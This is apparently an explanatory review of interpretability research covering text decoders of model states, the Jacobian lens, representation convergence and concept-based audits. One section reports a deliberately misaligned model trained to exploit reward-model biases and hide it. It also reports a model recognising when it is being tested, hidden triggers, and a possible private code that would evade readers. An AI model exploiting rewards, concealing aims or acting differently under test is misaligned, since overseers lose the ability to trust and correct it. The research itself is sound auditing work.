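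The midpoint becomes more interesting if its effect on later layers can't be predicted from the two ends. Suppose a model gives the word "paradox" a probability of 2% in the "love" state and 10% in the "theorem" state. The average is 6%, so a measured value of 30% at the midpoint would need an explanation. But later layers do not simply average their inputs, and surprises of this size might occur halfway between many pairs of states. The researchers would therefore have to compare this pair with familiar ones, such as love and hate, and with random pairs.

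They would also have to show that the model reaches the midpoint without intervention. An intervention can push a network into a state that no ordinary text produces, and its behaviour there may be unrelated to how it normally works. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the point's existence is not interesting in itself, and require it to lie in a stable region, take part in later computation and have systematic effects.

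A search for such midpoints would produce false alarms. A list of 1,000 concepts has about 500,000 pairs, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 5,000 of them by chance. Pierucci and colleagues recommend confirming each candidate on new data with a procedure fixed in advance. A second test at the same threshold would reduce the false alarms to about 50.

Another of their suggestions is a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, a late branch in a computer program, and a picture in which the apparent subject turns out to be background. People would probably describe this as "an expectation that turns out to be wrong", but the model's grouping might be more precise. If the description fitted 80% of cases, researchers could reword or redraw the other 20% and test them again. Cases that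 then fitted the description would suggest noise, while those that didn't fit in any version would show that the description was incomplete and might help someone improve it.

Pierucci and colleagues also imagine a model that places a Bach cadence closer to a proof strategy than to another piece of music. Which is closer depends on the distance measure. If the cadence is at (0, 0), the proof strategy at (3, 0) and the other piece at (0, 4), the proof strategy is closer by ordinary distance. If the measure doubles differences in the first coordinate, the proof strategy is 6 away and the other piece, still 4 away, is closer. To test whether the similarity affects the model's processing, researchers could swap the internal state for the cadence with the one for the proof strategy and check whether later layers respond the same way.

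The paper's table of invented structures includes some that would probably turn out to be other kinds of non-human feature:

| Invented structure | How researchers would recognise it | Likely result of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic braid | Clause depth, word position, punctuation and length all shift together | Compound, if a formula links them |
| Branching form | It appears while several continuations are still possible, before one wins | Unnamed, if people can learn to spot it |
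| Equivalence class | Later layers treat several unrelated-looking states as interchangeable | Unclear until someone studies the members |
| Xenofold | It extends over many layers, and no single measurement captures it | Inexpressible in the weak sense, if every short description fails |

The descriptions in the middle column are short and use ordinary words, and anyone who proposes an example has to give a description like this. They describe how to find each structure, but not always what its members have in common.

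### Evidence that no short description exists

Pierucci and colleagues look for three things in a real candidate for an inexpressible feature: researchers can find the structure repeatedly, changing it affects the model, and attempts to describe its meaning give weak or unstable results while the structure itself stays the same. The first two establish that the feature exists and matters. Only the third bears on whether it is expressible, and weak or unstable descriptions can have other causes. Labels also vary when people or models write them carelessly or from too few examples, or when the feature is an XOR rule whose parts look irrelevant on their own.

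Researchers making a serious attempt to express the feature would therefore search for compound rules, give at least a few people several months of practice with feedback, and coin words for any partial patterns they found. If all of this failed, the researchers would have good evidence that the feature is inexpressible in the weak sense for those people at that time, but they would not have shown that it depends on a concept nobody could acquire.

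A computer can sometimes rule out every description up to a certain length. This requires a fixed vocabulary and a time limit for applying each description. At a million descriptions per second, testing every 35-bit description would take about nine and a half hours. Testing every 50-bit description would take 36 years, and every 60-bit description nearly 37,000 years, unless the descriptions' form allowed a shortcut.

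Mathematicians cannot always replace the search with a proof either. Suppose that descriptions are computer programs with no time limit, and that a program looks through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some property has no description shorter than a billion bits, then prints that property. The program would itself be a description of the property, and it would be far shorter than a billion bits, so a sound proof of that kind cannot exist. Gregory Chaitin turned this reasoning into a general theorem.

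For a feature of the model with eight billion weights, the shortest description is at most about 128 billion bits long, the combined length of the weights, the program and the direction. With decades of computing, an exhaustive search might raise the lower limit on that length to about 50 bits in a chosen vocabulary. A page of text is about 24,000 bits, which is between the two limits, so they don't determine whether a one-page description exists.

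## How much of a language model's internal state can be put into words?

No computer can try every page-long description of a feature. But a language model can write half a page about one internal state, and researchers can measure how much of the state another model can recover from that text. The natural language autoencoder, the text decoder that Anthropic released in May 2026, is based on this idea.

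### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they want to study. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the internal states. The second, the verbalizer, receives one of these states in place of a word in its prompt and writes up to about 500 tokens of text. The third, the reconstructor, has only the target's layers up to the one under study. It receives only the text and produces a list of numbers that should match the original state.

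Training has two stages. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received a middle-layer state as an input word. The researchers therefore cut off ordinary documents at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to turn the state at the cut into this description, and the reconstructor to turn the description back into the state.

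In the second stage, nobody supplies descriptions. The verbalizer writes several texts about the same state, the reconstructor rebuilds the state from each one, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the texts that led to the smallest errors. The reconstructor trains on the same texts. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original style.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

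fraction = 1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h is the original state, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all states. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the rabbit's state was (3, 4) and the kettle's was (4, −3), so the average is (3.5, 0.5). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 12.5 for either state. If the reconstructor returned (3, 2) for the rabbit and (4, −1) for the kettle, each squared error would be 4, and the fraction would be 1 − 4/12.5 = 0.68.

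The first stage of training usually brings the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the second stage raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the missing part could be

These figures do not mean that 20% to 40% of the state is inexpressible, in either the weak or the strong sense. One reason is that the texts are short. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,500 bits, and readable English carries far fewer. The layer of 4,096 numbers described earlier holds 65,536 bits. Many of those are probably noise that a description can leave out, but a longer text could recover more of the rest.

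The fraction also rises with training, by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, a day and a half of training on 16 processors raised it from 0.38 to 0.71. A longer run would probably raise it further, so some of the remainder is probably due to limited training, not the limits of English.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct statement in a text can even fail to raise the score. Suppose the state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A text that correctly gives the second number as zero rules out two of these. But the remaining two average (0, 0), just as all four did, so the reconstructor's best single guess is still (0, 0), and the verbalizer gets no reward for the statement even though it is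 true and informative.

The fraction does not measure importance either. If one direction accounted for 1% of the variation but determined whether the model refused a request, a text that captured everything else would score 0.99. The score also leaves out each state's overall size, because the researchers scale every state to the same length before comparing them.

### What the recovered part could be

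The reconstructor may recover part of the internal state from text that people can't understand. The second stage rewards the verbalizer only for texts that help the reconstructor, so the two models could develop a private code in which "teapot" stood for a direction unrelated to teapots. In some early runs without the first stage, the texts turned into gibberish while the fraction kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the finished system's texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. The fraction fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in the exact wording, but it does not rule out a code in the content, since a false detail such as the name of a king would remain after translation.

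The reconstructor might also recover a feature that the text never describes. It starts as a copy of the target's early layers, so if the text quotes part of the input, the reconstructor can process the quotation much as the target did and reach a similar state. That state could include a feature that nobody can express. The verbalizer sometimes copies sentences from the input, but it cannot copy everything because the training inputs are longer than the texts it can write.

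Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from describing it. At a party, "the man with the champagne" may pick out the right guest even if his glass contains water. Similarly, a text can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does.

Chalnev independently developed a similar system and obtained a result that fits this objection. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the system's texts identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same states. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mainly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

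Lek and colleagues summarise research by Zhang and Turner in which systems with different starting points rebuilt states about equally well, but produced texts that differed in plausibility. This is a more direct reason not to treat the fraction as a measure of readability. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a check that compares the score of the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to that of an independent reconstructor. If the original pair used a private code, the two scores would differ.

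### False details

The texts often contain verifiably false claims about the input. For example, the text for a passage on Korean historical records referred to a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring words were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for an auditor to use to judge individual claims.

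Lek and colleagues tested the four systems that Anthropic released for open models. One language model used only the text to answer questions about the input, such as its topic or tense. Another compared each claim in the text with the input.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly from the text | Claims that the input contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
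| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The texts are therefore informative but unreliable. The last column probably overstates how often they are wrong about the state, because a state can contain more than the input does. When Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", the word had not yet appeared, so a correct description of the plan would have counted as unsupported in this comparison. Other errors can't be explained this way. For an input that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one text gave three different names, all wrong.

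The two groups disagree about whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained the system on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstruction improved. They also tried a reward for narrowing down the possible states, as in the example with four states. This kept most of the gain in usefulness, and unsupported claims increased less, so the errors are at least partly due to the original reward.

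### Finding a planted aim

A text that is wrong in its details can still help an auditor if it suggests where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

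The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use tools. To win, it had to discover the common cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that agents with the text decoder but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the decoder won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals.

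Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward model bias. In a typical successful run with the text decoder, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a text that described this as a known bias of reward models.

The source of that phrase is uncertain. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had been trained on the same invented documents and might have supplied the idea from its own weights instead of reading it from the state. The phrase would help the auditor either way, but it would show what the state contained only if the verbalizer had read it there. The choice of layer also mattered, since a decoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

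Another experiment examined the state's contents more directly. The texts indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. Adding an internal direction associated with being tested made the texts mention tests more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. More realistic prompts reduced these mentions or left them unchanged in all eleven sets of tests, though some differences were small enough to be chance.

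English can express both "the model is being tested" and "reward models are biased", so these successes do not show how the decoder would handle a feature that English cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be in a form that a model cannot put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

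### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that looks for the part of a model's internal state that the model is ready to put into words (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text.

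The Jacobian is a table of sensitivities that records how much each number in the final layer changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier layer. The researchers averaged this table over 1,000 texts and over many pairs of earlier and later positions:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

The direction for a token w is then u_w J, where u_w is the token's direction in the output layer. A state might lead to the word "spider" in one passage for reasons specific to that passage, so averaging is needed to find what tends to produce the word in general.

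To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

About 25 token directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the state, after subtracting what random directions would explain. This figure covers only about 25 directions at a time, so it doesn't show that only 10% of the state can be put into words. There are more token directions than numbers in the state, so it may be possible to reproduce any state with enough of them.

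A small share of the variation can also have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split each of the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of token directions, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped in the token-direction part of a different concept, that concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped in the remainder.

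To test what the model uses the small part for, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It also did better on maths problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

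The model can use the same information in both ways. When given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Gabriel García Márquez. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the answer to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model wrote in Spanish with or without the replacement, so the information it used to choose that language was not in the direction the lens had found.

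Line breaks show even more clearly that a feature can be absent from the lens and still be easy for people to express. The model can continue a passage and break the lines at the right width, which requires it to track their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. English can describe this feature as "the number of characters in this line". The sparse-autoencoder entries outside the lens's reach were mostly about syntax and similar bookkeeping, which also gives little reason to think that the other 90% is alien.

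The most obvious limitation of the lens is that each direction stands for a single token, so it has no direction for a name or phrase that spans several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for such cases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to derive a direction from the text of a longer phrase and then measure how well that direction fits the state in competition with the rest of the vocabulary.

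An outside interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper was convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that many of their parts can use. The researcher and collaborators reproduced several of the experiments on a Qwen model. In that model, the lens tended to show Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean?" when a sentence was ambiguous, such as a line that could be either prose or verse. English would need several tokens for that question, so the lens might miss the same feature in a model with a mostly English vocabulary.

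The same reviewer considered the lens useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. Another outside test supports this caution. The lens did not clearly outperform a simple analysis of the words in the transcript at detecting when a small Qwen model had silently followed a planted hint.

### Looking where the words are

Both of Anthropic's methods produce words because their designers built them to. The text decoder learned its style from descriptions written by another language model, and the lens has one direction for each item in a vocabulary. Pierucci and colleagues argue that much of the research on model internals is also biased toward what can be put into words. Probes test only for concepts that someone has already named. Methods that add a personality trait to a model start from a written description of the trait. Even when a method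 needs no labels, researchers commonly judge it by whether people can label what it finds.

They compare the situation to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi: if the universe has room for so many aliens, why has nobody seen any? Neural networks can organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers mostly report familiar concepts. This may be because they have mostly searched for those.

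This effect could be strong. Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 features match human concepts, and a method detects 90% of those but only 5% of the others. It would find 540 human features and 20 non-human ones, so 96% of the features it found would be human. If 900 of the features matched human concepts, the figure would be 99%. The reported share would barely change, even though the model would have 100 non-human features instead of 400.

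This is a good reason not to treat published findings as a complete count of a model's features, but it is not evidence that the missing features exist. Models could also be expected to contain human concepts because they learn mainly from human writing. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and expect a large overlap between human and model concepts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to start from structures found without labels, then count how many of those structures people could describe accurately. A loose standard of accuracy would bias that count too. For instance, descriptions such as "starts with b" seemed to fit the letter entries in Gemma's dictionary until someone tested them on the whole vocabulary.

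### Do separate models arrive at the same features?

Comparing representations can also provide evidence, without anyone having to name a feature. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text. If the structure of the world causes this convergence, people might share much of that representation. Pierucci and colleagues describe a related hypothesis, that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain.

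Researchers test for convergence by giving two models the same items and comparing how the models arrange them. One method finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two lists share. With 1,001 items, two unrelated models would share 1% of neighbours by chance. Other methods compare the two models' similarities between all pairs of items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For many of the whole-arrangement methods, the similarity expected by chance rises with the number of neurons in a layer. Depth can also inflate similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models allow more comparisons (2,304 for two 48-layer models, against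 144 for two 12-layer models), so their best match by chance is likely to be higher.

To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that they no longer matched between the two models, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared. The same items were still neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed.

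*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. The earlier comparison changed two things at once, because its local method considered only which items were related, while its global methods also depended on how strongly they were related. The researchers therefore connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and checked whether different models linked the same items. After the same correction, models shared more of these links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. The overlap shrank as the researchers required the links' lengths to match more closely.

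Both papers therefore support some real convergence between models, but less than the original hypothesis suggested, and they allow for features found in only one model. For example, the point halfway between "love" and Gödel's theorem depends on distances, which models agree on least. Earlier research cited by Gröger and colleagues also suggests that part of the agreement may come from similar training data rather than from the world itself.

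Even if different models learned exactly the same features, that would not show that people can understand them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could independently learn the same distinction even if it matches no human concept. Image classifiers already come close to this, since the same barely perceptible change to an image often fools networks of different designs.

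## What do audits that start from human concepts miss?

Researchers can compare two models without naming any features, but most practical audits start from named ones. Before a hospital uses a skin-cancer classifier, auditors might list things that could mislead it, such as rulers, plasters and pen marks on the skin, and test whether each one does.

An audit that starts from a list of human concepts can fail in two ways. The model may use a feature that is not on the list, so nobody tests for it. Or a listed concept may get a misleading score, either because the model does not use the concept or because the score also reflects information that the concept's name does not cover.

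Both can happen at once. Suppose the auditors at the packing plant list "came from the orchard with the roughest pickers" but not the ripple. The ripple appears only in photographs from the camera over that orchard's belt, so a test for the orchard gives a high score. The auditors report that the classifier recognises the orchard, but it actually relies on the ripple. If the plant swaps the two cameras, the classifier will start marking down fruit from the wrong orchard.

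### Probes and concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector, or CAV, lets an auditor test whether a concept affects the model's output, which a probe alone does not. The auditor collects examples with and without the concept, finds the direction in the internal state that separates them, and measures how the output responds to a small push along that direction. If the model ignores the concept, the push should have no consistent effect.

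Probe scores depend on the auditor's examples as well as on the model. Suppose a classifier's internal state records only whether an apple is bruised. The auditor has 500 bruised apples, 400 of them from the north orchard, and 500 unbruised apples, 100 of them from the north orchard. A probe that predicts "north" for every bruised apple and "not north" for every unbruised one is right 80% of the time, although the classifier has no information about orchards. If bruising and orchard were unrelated in the sample, the same probe would be right half the time.

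CAVs are meant to measure how much a model uses a concept, but a CAV for one concept can also pick up others that occur with it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The CAVs for beards and neckties pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

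Both methods need examples that somebody has already sorted by concept. The labels can come from records instead of from looking, so these methods can still detect some imperceptible features. For example, an auditor who knows which camera took each photograph can train a probe for the camera. Without such a record, the auditor has no labels to train on.

An audit that starts from a list of human concepts can miss an unnamed feature because nobody would think to list it. A probe could still learn such a feature from examples. For instance, trained workers could sort apples by the look of the skin near the stalk, and a probe could learn from their answers even if they had no word for that look.

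An audit can miss a compound feature even when it lists all the feature's parts. Probes may detect each part perfectly without showing how the model combines them. If the model uses an exclusive-or rule, each part looks irrelevant to the output when examined alone.

The only labels available for an inexpressible feature are the model's own readings, so a probe trained on them would recover the direction those readings came from.

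### Dividing a layer among the concepts

Rane and colleagues attribute many false alarms to testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, analyzes all the listed concepts together with the outcome that the model predicts, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each of these explains, given the others.

The method first finds a weighted mix of the concepts and a direction in the layer that vary together as strongly as possible. It records how much of the layer's variation this pair explains, subtracts the pair and looks for another, until a new pair would add very little. It then divides the credit for each mix. The concept with the largest weight comes first, and each later concept gets credit only for what it adds. The results are shares of the layer's variation:

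shares of the concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

Suppose sex alone explains 30% of the variation in a layer, income alone explains 12%, and the two together explain 31%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON attributes 30% of the variation to sex and 1% to income, and leaves 69% unexplained. Testing the concepts separately would have made income look much more important, at 12%.

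Variation that two concepts share does not belong uniquely to either, so assigning it to the stronger one is a convention, which Rane and colleagues chose to reduce false alarms. The rule also compares only concepts on the list. If the list contains the orchard but not the ripple, the rule can still assign variation due to the ripple to the orchard.

The researchers first tested ICON on simulated pictures made of simple shapes, where they knew what influenced each network. Only 15 of 100 concepts affected the pictures, and most of the others were correlated with those 15. The researchers trained 90 networks, gave each auditing method 30 of the concepts and 500 pictures, and compared the resulting shares with the true ones. They scored the error from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement).

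| Part of the network | ICON's error | Error of the best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Later hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

An error of 0.34 still means that about a third of the credit is misassigned. The best alternatives to ICON were standard regression measures, not probes or CAVs. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON gave them grew by at most a fifth.

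The "true" shares describe what a layer contains, which may differ from what the network uses to produce its answer. In the earlier hidden layer, 72% to 84% of the true importance belonged to concepts that were visible in the picture but irrelevant to the answer. At the output, these concepts' share was 1% to 2%. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers to see whether it lasts until the output.

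### A planted shortcut and two brain-scan models

In a more realistic test, the researchers added an artificial microscope-lens mark to photographs of skin. They trained ten skin-cancer classifiers, varying the share of melanoma photographs with the mark from 0% to 90%, and audited all ten with the same pictures. The more often a classifier had seen the mark with melanoma, the more its accuracy depended on the mark, by up to 7 percentage points. ICON's score for the mark at the output, measured as a share of what the listed concepts and diagnoses explained, rose from about 0% to 43%.

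The early layers represented the mark even in the classifier trained without it, because the mark was in the test pictures. It disappeared from that classifier's later layers but remained through to the output in a classifier trained with the mark on 40% of melanomas.

The researchers then tried to provoke false alarms. They audited the classifier that had never seen the mark, using sets of pictures in which the mark was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time, while the probe's figure rose to as much as 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that had appeared in no training set, ICON again stayed below 1%. One type of CAV gave the timestamp about 9%, and another varied between 0.5% and 11% across sets of pictures.

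Nobody knew which concepts two brain-scan models relied on, so the researchers checked ICON's results in other ways. The first model distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while a probe also pointed to drinking and several health measures. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result.

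The second model estimated people's ages, with an average error of 2.9 years. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status highest, probably because retired people are older. A statistical test found that the estimates depended on three concepts beyond age, and these were ICON's top three. The test found no dependence on the three concepts that only the probe ranked highly.

### What the unexplained share can mean

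In the skin-cancer classifiers, ICON left about 80% or more of the variation in every hidden layer unexplained. The concept list contained only nine artefacts and nine diagnoses and left out ordinary features such as lesion size, so the unexplained share is not an estimate of how much of a layer is non-human.

A listed concept can also end up in the unexplained share if the network encodes it in a way that a straight-line method cannot follow. Suppose the packing plant's lamp can be on the left, in the centre or on the right, equally often, and the auditors record its position t as −1, 0 or 1. One neuron responds whenever the lamp is off-centre, so its value is t². The covariance between the two is

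E[t · t²] − E[t] · E[t²] = 0 − 0 = 0

ICON would attribute none of this neuron's value to the lamp's position, although the position is on the list and completely determines that value. The unexplained share would be 100%, the same as if the neuron tracked a feature that was missing from the list and unrelated to everything on it, so an auditor couldn't tell the two cases apart from this number.

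The auditors could add "off-centre" to the list and run the audit again. If the unexplained share fell to zero, they would know the encoding had been the problem. If it stayed the same, they would have ruled out only one of countless ways to encode the position. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet separate missing concepts from non-linear encoding.

In the brain-age model, age explained about 77% of the variation in the estimates and the other listed concepts explained less than 1%. The remaining 22% or so does not follow actual age, so it makes up most of the "brain-age gap", which researchers hope to use as a sign of disease. The audit makes it less likely that sex, income or the listed scanner settings produce the gap, but the gap could still reflect disease or a shortcut that nobody listed.

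### Models that must decide through named concepts

Some developers build the list of concepts into the model. The first stage of a concept bottleneck model gives each named concept a score, and the second stage predicts the answer from those scores. A bird classifier might score "curved beak" and "red wing" before naming the species. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

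This should prevent the model from using anything that isn't on the list. But training rewards correct answers, so the first stage may learn to encode other useful information in the exact values of the scores, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a classifier of this type has to find bruised apples, and one of its concepts is "sticker missing", which has nothing to do with bruising. The first stage might give these scores:

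| | Sound apple | Bruised apple |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker present | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sticker missing | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Treating scores above 0.5 as "missing" gives the correct answer for every apple. But a second stage with several cut-offs can also detect the bruise from the same score.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A concept's score leaks if

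I(score; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

If half the apples are bruised, the true state of the sticker gives 0 bits of information about bruising, while the score gives 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts, and then two scores share more information with each other than the true concepts do.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded a basketball team's name in its score for "young" because the name helped it predict "male". Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious possibility, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts, so the model learns to encode that information in the aggressiveness score.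 A doctor who corrects the score would unknowingly change the hidden information too.

Leakage can come from an incomplete list of concepts or from a second stage that is too simple for the task. If the answer depends on an exclusive-or of two listed concepts and the second stage can only add up scores, the model can improve by encoding the answer in one of the two concepts' scores. A compound feature can therefore leak even when all its parts are listed. But if the second stage is suitable and nothing leaks, this audit handles compound features better than the other kinds, because the auditor can read the rule from the second stage.

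Developers can put an imperceptible or unnamed feature on the list of concepts if they have records of it, but they are unlikely to list one that nobody suspects. They cannot list an inexpressible feature at all. The model may be less accurate without the missing features. It can still use them if information about them leaks into the values of the listed concepts, but they are then labeled as those concepts.

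### How much leaks in practice

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines concept bottleneck models trained on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers first trained ordinary classifiers using only people's descriptions of each photograph in terms of 112 concepts. The best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. This is not a strict ceiling on the accuracy possible from the concepts alone, because only one person described each photograph and some of the descriptions were wrong. But the concept bottleneck models did much better, so the researchers looked for the source of the extra accuracy.

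They compared standard concept bottleneck models with concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers as well as a visible score. The second stage of an embedding model uses those lists, so information can reach it without appearing in the scores. They tried to predict the species from the visible scores alone, first using the exact scores and then rounding them to yes or no.

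| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from exact scores | Accuracy from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Standard | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

In the second row, 15 percentage points of accuracy came from information outside the visible scores. The standard models lost little accuracy when the researchers used only the scores, so most of their extra information was in the scores.

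Rounding is a common defence against leakage, but it barely helped the models trained with concept labels assigned by species. Those labels are identical for every photograph of a species, even when the bird's legs or tail are not visible. The first stage can therefore recognise the species by any cue and then fill in the concepts that usually go with it. Rounded answers can still identify the species, because eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 200 species and these models give 112.

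The species-level labels matched what people saw in individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Both models reproduced about 95% of these labels, so they must often have predicted concepts that nobody could see in the photograph.

To find where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues built models whose first stage could use only small patches of the picture. The accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information came from the wider view. But even with small patches, the scores weren't always based on the right part of the bird. With labels assigned per species, the strongest evidence was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, which were often scored from the head instead.

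In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In the embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, with little warning for someone watching the scores.

A low leakage score is not always reassuring either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the answer in four types of model, where zero means none. The standard type scored 0.0523, the embedding type 0.0982 and ProbCBM 0.1084. The fourth type, ECBM, scored only 0.0017, but it predicts the answer directly from the image, so it has little need for extra information in its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such routes around the concepts as another form of leakage.

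Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate. But they object to crediting the listed concepts with accuracy that came from elsewhere.

### Learning the concepts first and naming them later

Developers can avoid an incomplete list of concepts by letting the model learn its own intermediate quantities and naming them afterwards. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) did this in *Gated Concept Adapters* for models that classify emotions, news topics and toxic comments. The final prediction depends only on these quantities, which the researchers call concept dimensions.

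The models clearly used these dimensions. In the main emotion model, removing the ten dimensions that most supported an emotion lowered that emotion's probability by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 for ten dimensions chosen at random.

Naming the dimensions was harder. Language models proposed and chose a name for each one, based on the phrases and examples that activated it. Three automated reviews then checked whether this evidence supported the name. Of 300 sampled names, 65% passed under a strict standard and 71.3% passed under a looser one.

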